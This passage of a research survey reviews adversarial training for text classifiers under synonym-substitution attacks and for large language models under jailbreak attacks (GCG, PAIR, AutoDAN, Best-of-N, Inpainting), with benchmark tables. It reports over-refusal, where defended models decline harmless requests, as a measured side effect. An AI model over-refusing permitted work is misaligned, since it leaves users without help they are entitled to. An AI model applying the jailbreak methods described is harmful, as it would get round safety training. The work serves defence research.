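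Zhou and colleagues then removed one part of DNE at a time. In this experiment, the full method had 75.4% accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack. Accuracy fell to 30.4% without the second ring of synonyms, 40.8% without the gradient search and 66.0% without averaging at test time. It fell to 62.6% when training updated only the original word's vector. The full method updates the vectors of all the synonyms together, so the hull moves as a unit and its words stay close together.

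### Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination

Dong and colleagues also search the hull, which is smaller than the ball or box around the word vectors that earlier methods searched. In the example, the hull has an area of 4, the smallest box around it has an area of 16, and the smallest circle has an area of about 25. They also measured these areas for real synonym sets, using GloVe vectors projected into two dimensions. On average, the hull covered 8.4% of the area of the smallest enclosing ball and 29.2% of that of the smallest box.

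The difference is greater in a 300-dimensional space than in two dimensions. Nine points span at most eight dimensions, so their convex hull has no volume in that space. Training on a ball or box therefore includes perturbations that no listed synonym could produce, which Dong and colleagues argue makes it harder to learn anything useful.

The hull itself still contains many points that aren't words. For a linear classifier this does no harm, because the loss is always highest at a corner, which is a real synonym. For a deep network, the worst point may be an average of several words, and an attacker can't type an average. Dong and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the loss that the search tries to raise. The penalty is proportional to the entropy of the weights,

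−Σⱼ wⱼ log wⱼ

which is zero when one word has all the weight. In the example, it is 1.39 for four equal weights and 0.92 when "picture" has a weight of 0.71. The search therefore favours sparse combinations, with most of the weight on one word, and the method's name is Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC). The rest of the training uses a loss like that of TRADES.

For a convolutional network on IMDB, the penalty raised accuracy from 75.1% to 78.2% under the genetic attack and from 61.6% to 75.7% under PWWS. Clean accuracy also rose slightly. The next table compares search regions for an LSTM on IMDB. In the genetic attack used there, a language model filtered out replacements that did not fit the context.

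| Training region | Clean | Genetic | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Ball | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| Box, with interval bounds | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| Single synonyms chosen by gradient | 83.2% | 72.5% | 66.7% |
| Hull with sparsity (ASCC) | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |

Without the filter, ASCC had 76.7% accuracy under the genetic attack, close to DNE's 77.2%, although DNE had higher clean accuracy in Zhou and colleagues' tests. ASCC reduced clean accuracy much more on BERT, a Google language model that researchers often adapt for classification. It raised BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%.

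Much of the protection comes from the word vectors. Dong and colleagues took the vectors from an ASCC-trained LSTM, froze them, and trained a new LSTM in the ordinary way. It had 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for one with GloVe vectors. This is plausibly because ASCC brings the vectors of synonyms closer together, so swapping one synonym for another changes the input less.

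### Mixing original and adversarial sentences

AMDA, short for adversarial and mixup data augmentation, averages whole sentences instead of the vectors of single words, as DNE and ASCC do. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) first attack an ordinary classifier and add the successful adversarial sentences to the training set with their original labels. During training, AMDA draws random pairs from this enlarged set and mixes each pair inside BERT, at the 7th, 9th or 12th layer, as manifold mixup does for images. Either sentence in a pair can be original or adversarial. The network trains on both the unmixed sentences and the mixtures.

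The experiments used BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same design. SST-2 is a set of single sentences from film reviews. The figures are accuracies under the TextFooler attack, for the version of AMDA that mixes one summary vector per sentence.

| Training | BERT, SST-2 | RoBERTa, IMDB | RoBERTa, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.97% | 6.35% | 25.53% |
| Stored adversarial sentences | 9.01% | 12.50% | 44.61% |
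| Mixing alone | 4.61% | 22.34% | 22.63% |
| AMDA | 17.35% | 49.18% | 51.32% |

AMDA did better than either of its parts, and its clean accuracy stayed within about one point of ordinary training's. However, the IMDB test used only 488 reviews, and some attacks changed much of the text. PWWS replaced 60% of the words on average when it attacked one AMDA version of RoBERTa on IMDB. Replacing that many words may change a review's meaning, so the classifier's new answer isn't necessarily an error.

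Si and colleagues also showed that a fixed set of adversarial sentences can be a misleading test. They attacked a BERT classifier on IMDB with TextFooler, which lowered its accuracy to 3.48%, and saved the altered reviews. They then trained BERT again on the same data with a different random seed and no defence. The new classifier got 76.64% of the saved reviews right, but its accuracy was only 1.64% when TextFooler attacked it directly. As with images, researchers have to generate new adversarial examples for each model they test.

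### What if the attacker has a different list?

DNE and ASCC train on a synonym list, and the first tests let the attacker use the same one, but a real attacker can use any thesaurus. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gave the attacker and defender lists built from different word vectors. For words on both lists, the attacker's list still included 73% of the defender's synonyms. The attacker could choose from up to 50 synonyms per word and change up to 30% of the words in a news item. The other two attacks in the table are TextBugger, which can also misspell words, and BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to suggest replacements.

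| Training of BERT on AG News | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| Stored adversarial sentences | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% |
| AMDA | 94.3% | 37.5% | 36.4% | 39.1% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 28.2% | 42.4% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 37.0% | 32.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |

When Li and colleagues gave DNE and ASCC the attacker's list, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. Access to the list accounts for more than half of each method's gain over ordinary training. AMDA did no better here than training on stored adversarial sentences. Both of these methods also require advance knowledge, because someone has to choose an attack to generate the training sentences. The ranking changed on IMDB, where accuracy under TextFooler was 28.0% for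 DNE and 19.0% for both AMDA and stored sentences.

FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' method, needs no synonym list. It applies continuous perturbations to the word vectors, and the resulting vectors need not correspond to any word. An earlier version, FreeLB, kept these changes very small. Li and colleagues removed the limit and took 30 gradient steps, and accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 31.6% to 51.5%. This complicates Dong and colleagues' case for the hull. Although a small region suits a known synonym list, a larger one may also cover synonyms that the defender didn't expect.

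Li and colleagues found another problem with defences that combine predictions for many altered copies of a text. One such defence, SAFER, had 31.8% accuracy under TextFooler when it averaged the output scores and 78.6% when it took a majority vote. TextFooler looks for replacements that lower the correct class's score, but a vote often stays the same until the answer is about to change, so the attack has little to guide it, much like a gradient attack on a model with gradient masking. Accuracy with voting may therefore be lower under an attack designed for votes.

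### Tests on newer classifiers

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, attacked complete test sets instead of samples of them. On SST-2, DNE raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler only from 6.32% to 10.94%, and lowered its clean accuracy from 92.09% to 86.72%. The paper's own method, PURE, removes the direction in which a sentence's word representations vary most. It reached 30.37% accuracy under TextFooler and 90.88% on clean text, without training on adversarial examples.

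Qwen2.5, a much newer language model than BERT, was no more robust to TextFooler on SST-2. Without a defence, its accuracy fell from 93.47% on clean text to 5.66% under attack, slightly below BERT's. PURE helped Qwen2.5 less than it helped BERT, raising its accuracy under attack to 13.18% when it removed three directions instead of one.

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) compares ASCC with a penalty on how fast the output can change as the word vectors change. On IMDB, with an LSTM that reads in both directions, ASCC had 84.3% clean accuracy and between 74.2% and 76.8% under three attacks. The penalty gave 89.6% clean accuracy and between 76.8% and 84.3% under attack. With the same penalty, S4, a newer design for processing long sequences, had between 42.6% and 52.6% accuracy under attack.

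*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), a follow-up, also penalises curvature and reports much higher accuracy under attack. On Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions on ten topics, a convolutional network had 90.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 67.3% for the 2025 method. But the 90.7% counts only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. Its clean accuracy was only 63.3%, so the 90.7% corresponds to about 57% of all texts. The 67.3% is unchanged from the 2025 paper, which appears to have sampled texts whether or not the network had classified them correctly. If so, the older method was more robust on this dataset.

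### Typos and simple substitutions

Random substitution is the simplest augmentation for text, and its accuracy under attack is closer to ASCC's on short texts than on long ones. On IMDB, Dong and colleagues found that models trained on random synonym combinations were 46.0 points less accurate under the genetic attack than models trained with ASCC. The gap was only 7.8 points on SNLI, a set of short sentence pairs with far fewer combinations to cover.

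Wang and colleagues gave each SST-2 training sentence one to four adversarial versions. BERT became more robust as the number grew, but the improvement levelled off at three or four.

Typos need their own training examples, because a synonym hull contains no misspellings. In Wang and colleagues' tests, DNE lowered BERT's accuracy under the TextBugger attack on five of six datasets. On SST-2, accuracy fell from 30.37% to 24.11%. Part of this drop comes from lower accuracy on clean text, but the attack also succeeded on a larger share of the sentences that BERT had classified correctly.

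Classifiers can learn to handle simple typos fairly easily. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) trained ModernBERT, an updated version of BERT, to detect AI-generated text, using pairs of original and altered texts. Under simple character changes, the detector's AUROC was about 0.998, meaning it almost always scored an AI-generated text higher than a human one. AUROC was 0.967 when look-alike letters from other alphabets replaced the originals, and 0.962 when synonyms replaced words. A detector in use must also avoid false alarms. With false alarms limited to 1% of human texts, it caught only 53.3% of AI-generated texts that combined several word-level changes.

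*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition between detectors of AI-generated text, had a similar result. The competitors knew the possible attacks in advance, and the two best teams detected 97.7% of the AI-generated texts. Extra spaces and missing articles were easy to handle. Synonym replacement and paraphrasing remained difficult even for teams that had the code for these attacks, probably because preprocessing can't undo such changes and the altered texts differ a lot from ordinary AI-generated ones.

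## Do they protect large language models?

Adversarial training makes large language models harder to trick into giving harmful answers, but new kinds of attack still work, and the trained models usually refuse harmless requests more often. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway.

Adversarial training has a different goal for chat models than for image classifiers. An image classifier has to keep its answer when a picture changes slightly, while a chat model has to refuse a harmful request however someone words it, so no perturbation budget limits the attacker's text. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) therefore treats a prompt as a possible trigger for a harmful answer rather than as an input whose meaning has to stay the same. The model must also keep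 answering harmless requests, since it could otherwise resist every attack by refusing everything.

Researchers test defences with several kinds of attack:

- GCG uses gradients to find a string of tokens to add to the request.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request again and again.
- AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm.
- Best-of-N tries many random changes to the characters, such as shuffling the letters within words or switching capitals.
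- Inpainting uses another language model to write prompts that would fit a given harmful answer.

The attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. The combined rate counts a request if any of the attacks succeeds.

### Rewritten prompts or continuous perturbations

Training on rewritten prompts matches what attackers do, but finding the prompts is slow. R2D2, a 2024 method by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, trains on GCG prompts. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that each R2D2 example takes 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes through the model. The paper's own method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), takes ten of each. CAT perturbs the vectors that represent the tokens, as FreeLB++ does for text classifiers. Unlike the corners of a synonym hull,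 which are all real words, the perturbed vectors generally don't match any real token.

Over a whole training run, they count 166 million passes for R2D2 and 234,000 for CAT, about 700 times fewer. The saving in GPU time is smaller. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 hours on eight GPUs for R2D2 and 6 hours 40 minutes on two for CAT, so R2D2 uses about ten times as many GPU-hours.

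Xhonneux and colleagues tested CAT on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and found that it also protects against attacks made of real text. When they fine-tuned one model with a variant of the method but left out the perturbations, the model became no more robust, so the perturbations matter.

The comparison between CAT and R2D2 is less certain. On Zephyr-7B, Xhonneux and colleagues measured a PAIR success rate of 40% for R2D2 and 10% for CAT. Dékány and colleagues tested the released versions and measured 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT. PAIR results depend on the attacking model and the number of attempts, so they are hard to compare between papers.

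### Separate terms for safety and usefulness

CAT trains on harmful requests x, each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r, and on ordinary requests u with good answers a. Before each update, it searches for the perturbation δ that makes h most likely, moving each token's vector by at most ε. This is the inner step of the min-max objective, except that the attack aims at one particular answer. The loss, leaving out the weights on its terms, is

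−log p(r | x + δ) + log p(h | x + δ) − log p(a | u)

The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, the second makes the harmful answer less likely, and the third keeps the model useful. Without the third term, the model can learn to refuse every prompt.

Suppose that under attack a model gives the refusal a probability of 0.02 and the harmful answer 0.5. The two safety terms add up to 3.2. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.01, the sum falls to −4.5. Lowering the harmful answer's probability further, to 0.0001, reduces the loss by another 4.6 but hardly makes the model safer. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore nearly switch off each safety term once it passes a cut-off.

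Their variant CAPO trains without ordinary requests. It measures how much more the model favours the refusal over the harmful answer than the original model did, and steers this increase towards a fixed size to keep the model from drifting too far.

### Why perturbed vectors might protect against real text

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation based on a much simpler model. It is a linear version of the transformer, the design behind most language models, and it solves regression problems from examples in its prompt. Training perturbs the vectors that represent these examples, while the attacker changes the examples themselves. Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the error under attack that grows with

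Σᵢ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

where ε is the size of the training perturbations. The numbers σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which turns inputs into vectors, and they measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions.

For a fixed matrix, a larger ε lowers this bound. But the matrix results from training with ε, and the full bound has another term that ε does not reduce. The theorem therefore makes the transfer from vectors to text plausible but does not prove it for real language models.

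The bound is lowest when no singular value is very large or very small, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on the variance of the singular values to CAT's loss. They compared this method, ER-CAT, with CAT on six models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, four of which are shown in the table, using 100 harmful requests. Answer quality is how often a judging model rated the tested model's answers above those of an older OpenAI model, corrected for length.

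| Model | GCG success, CAT | GCG success, ER-CAT | Quality, original | Quality, CAT | Quality, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.86% | 36.66% | 65.13% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 90.96% | 15.76% | 29.09% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.70% | 67.51% | 65.76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 85.99% | 45.71% | 29.74% |

ER-CAT improved answer quality on two of these models and lowered it sharply on Llama-3.1-8B. The penalty may not have caused the improvements, because Fu and Wang also gave the safety terms a weight of 0.5 in CAT and only 0.1 in ER-CAT. That difference alone could make a model more useful and less robust, as happened with Vicuna. Changing the penalty's strength also had no consistent effect. CAT took 6 to 16 minutes per model, and ER-CAT took 9% to 36% longer.

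### MixAT: perturbing rewritten prompts

MixAT combines rephrasing with continuous perturbations. A language model first rephrases a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. Training then searches for a continuous perturbation around the rephrased version. By default, half of the batches use rephrased requests and half use the originals.

Dékány and colleagues trained on requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and tested on 40 others from it, so each test request counts for 2.5 percentage points. They combined six attacks with the unaltered request. To measure usefulness, they counted how many of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest the model answered. Many of these, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, resemble harmful ones.

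| Training | Zephyr-7B, combined attacks | Zephyr-7B, harmless answered | Llama-3-8B, combined attacks | Llama-3-8B, harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100.0% | 98.8% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| CAT | 67.5% | 50.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Rephrased requests only | 77.5% | 94.0% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| Both, in separate batches | 22.5% | 47.2% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
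| MixAT with some GCG prompts | 7.5% | 56.4% | 15.0% | 47.6% |

Neither kind of perturbation protects well alone. Training on rephrased requests nearly stopped attacks that rephrase, but GCG still succeeded on 55% of requests against Zephyr-7B. Searching around the rephrased requests also worked better than using the two kinds of perturbation in separate batches. MixAT lowered the combined attack success rate from 100% to 7.5% on a 32-billion-parameter model, the largest in any of these experiments.

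Training Llama-3-8B cost about $22 with MixAT and $32 with CAT. MixAT was cheaper because it used 300 updates instead of 760, although each update took about 70% longer. Adding GCG prompts to a tenth of the training mix raised the training time on a single newer GPU from 1 hour 40 minutes to 12 hours 50 minutes.

As with images, stored adversarial examples worked less well. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the examples against the original model before training, the combined rate on Llama-3-8B rose from 25% to 52.5%.

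MixAT combines different kinds of attack. Despite its name, it is not a form of mixup, because it never averages two examples or their labels. None of the papers that introduced CAT, MixAT and the later methods in this line tests mixup, CutMix or neighbourhood-aware training in its original form. Mixup would also have to be redefined here, since it is unclear what a model should write when its target is 70% a refusal and 30% a helpful answer.

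### Distributional Adversarial Training: sampling new prompts

Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods search thoroughly around too few prompts. A model can resist an elaborate attack and still comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or another language. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), creates more varied prompts in three steps:

1. Take a harmful answer for each of 100 HarmBench requests, and have a diffusion language model write 1,000 prompts that could lead to it.
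2. Try the prompts on the model to be trained, and keep the 16 per request that produce the most harmful answers.
3. Train on these 1,600 prompts with continuous perturbations, and penalise changes in the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts.

A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere, so it can generate a prompt from an answer. Hu and colleagues prove that the average loss on these generated prompts differs from the average loss on real prompts by at most 2M·d, where M is the largest possible size of the loss and d measures how much the two distributions of prompts differ. The two averages can never differ by more than 2M, so the theorem is informative only when d is small, and d is unknown for real language. Keeping only the most harmful prompts also changes the distribution of generated prompts.

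The next table shows results on 100 requests from another collection, JailbreakBench.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, GCG | PAIR | Inpainting | Combined attacks | Qwen2.5-14B, combined attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39% | 30% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 88% | 88% | 93% |
| MixAT with some GCG prompts | 4% | 3% | 77% | 77% | 75% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 32% | 36% | 18% |

DAT's advantage comes almost entirely from Inpainting, an attack that writes its prompts with the same method as DAT. DAT had therefore trained on this kind of attack, though not on the specific test requests. Against GCG and PAIR, DAT did no better than MixAT on Llama-3-8B. The results still show a serious weakness in the other methods, because the combined attack success rate against MixAT rose from 15% in its own tests to 77% when the tests included an unfamiliar attack.

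DAT and CAT left Llama-3-8B about equally useful. It answered 46.4% of the XSTest requests after training with either method, compared with 66.0% for the original model. Qwen2.5-14B answered 46.4% with DAT and 54.4% with CAT. Hu and colleagues give no training time, but DAT requires generating and testing 100,000 prompts before training starts.

Both parts of the method are necessary. Without continuous perturbations, Inpainting succeeded on 23% of requests, but Best-of-N succeeded on 88%. The quality of the prompts also matters, as it does for generated images. Among similarly useful models, training on the 16 most effective prompts per request stopped Inpainting on 78% of requests, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective.

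### WARDEN: giving harder examples more weight

WARDEN, which Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, changes how training averages the losses within a batch. It leaves the prompts and perturbations to another method, such as CAT. An example with loss Lᵢ gets a weight proportional to

exp(Lᵢ / T)

where T controls how unequal the weights are. Suppose three examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 3. With T = 10, the hard example gets 29% of the weight, close to an equal share. With T = 1, it gets 71%. WARDEN either learns T during training or calculates it for every batch, subject to a limit on how far the weights can move from equal shares.

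The table gives the success rate averaged over three attacks and the unaltered request, again using 40 HarmBench requests. Usefulness is the share of 40 very simple harmless requests that the model answered.

| Base method and model | Attack success, before | With WARDEN | Harmless answered, before | With WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPO, Mistral-7B | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| CAPO, Zephyr-7B | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
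| CAT, Llama-3-8B, T learned | 6.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% |
| CAT, Llama-3-8B, T calculated | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| MixAT, Llama-3-8B | 3.1% | 1.3% | 90.0% | 100.0% |

Mistral-7B clearly improved. Zephyr-7B became more robust but refused more than half of the simple requests. The smaller gains are no larger than the differences between training runs. For instance, the released CAT version of Llama-3-8B had an average rate of 1.3%, compared with 6.3% for the version that Zhang, Birrell and colleagues trained.

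The tests also left out PAIR and Inpainting, which broke CAT most often in other studies. The researchers acknowledge that reweighting known examples doesn't guarantee protection against very different attacks. They say their method needs about as much computing as the base methods, but they give no timings. The reweighting itself needs only a short calculation per batch.

### Adversarial Self-Distillation: recovering after an unsafe start

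Every refusal in CAT's training data is the same short apology. A model can learn to begin with that apology without learning what to do if its answer starts differently. Ordinary tests rarely detect this, because a model that always opens with a refusal passes them.

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, tested the DAT version of Qwen2.5-14B on harmful requests. In 100,000 answers, it produced only 268 different texts, and 99.66% of the answers were identical. When the researchers supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue, it no longer refused directly. It seldom complied, though, and mostly stopped early or repeated itself.

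Their method, Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD), trains on the model's own unsafe answers:

1. Attack the current model and collect the prompts that work.
2. Let the model, as the student, answer these prompts, and keep the answers that a judging model rates as harmful.
3. Show a frozen copy, the teacher, the original request without the attack, followed by the student's answer so far.
4. At each token, train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token.
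5. Train on harmless requests in the same way, so that the student's behaviour on them changes little.

The loss at each token is

Σᵥ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) and q(v) are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token v. If the student has begun a harmful answer and the teacher would turn back to a refusal, the loss is large at that point. Training therefore also covers the middle of an answer. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that the student's chance of eventually refusing differs from the teacher's by at most √(K/2), where K is the expected sum of these losses over the rest of the answer. For a difference of at most 0.1, K must be no more than 0.02, or 0.0001 per token in an answer of 200 tokens. At K = 2, the bound allows any difference.

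They trained on the same 100 HarmBench requests as DAT and tested on JailbreakBench:

| Model and training | PAIR | Inpainting | Combined attacks | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, no defence | 92% | 98% | 100% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 35% | 11% | 44% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASD | 3% | 11% | 14% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, no defence | 70% | 99% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 38% | 15% | 47% | 42.4% |
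| Llama-3-8B, ASD | 0% | 0% | 8% | 44.0% |

DAT's combined rate on Qwen2.5-14B was 18% in its own paper and 44% here, mainly because this version of PAIR was much stronger. ASD had an advantage because it trained on all the main types of attack in the test, including PAIR. For Llama-3-8B, the researchers also chose the training round with the lowest combined rate on the test requests, which makes the 8% somewhat optimistic.

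The evidence for recovery is mixed. On Qwen2.5-14B, ASD refused or steered away from the request more often than DAT after every compliant opening of one to 16 tokens. On Llama-3-8B, both complied in 9% of cases after eight tokens, and DAT refused explicitly more often (16% compared with 6%). ASD's lower attack success there must therefore come mostly from something other than better recovery.

ASD also needs a lot of computing. Each round of training begins with about 228,000 attack attempts, and the reported Qwen2.5-14B model took five rounds while the Llama-3-8B model took seven.

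### Over-refusal

Standard tests can miss over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. With ASD, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 78.9% to 78.2%, but the share of XSTest requests it answered fell from 84.0% to 31.2%. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that multiple-choice tests like MMLU usually leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user. A model may refuse most requests in a chat and still do well on a test that omits it.

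Some of these refusals depend on wording more than meaning. The R2D2 model refused to tell a story when the request was phrased as a command, like the harmful requests in its training data, but agreed when it was phrased as a polite question. Polite questions also got it to answer harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-14B, ASD raised the refusal rate from 8% to 68% for harmless requests that use words with a second, violent meaning. In one case, the model called ending a computer process inappropriate and then gave the commands for it.

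XSTest scores from different papers are not comparable, so only comparisons within one paper show how much a defence lowers the score. The original Llama-3-8B answered 98.0% of the requests in tests by Dékány and colleagues, 66.0% in those by Hu and colleagues, and 80.0% in those by Akhondzadeh and colleagues.

Including harmless requests in the training makes models less likely to refuse them. After one round of ASD, Llama-3-8B answered 75.6% of the XSTest requests when the training included harmless requests and none when it didn't. Developers can also weaken a defence after training. Dékány and colleagues multiplied the changes MixAT had made to Zephyr-7B's parameters by a constant. Values between 0.5 and 1 kept the model robust with little loss of usefulness, while values above 1 made it refuse too much.
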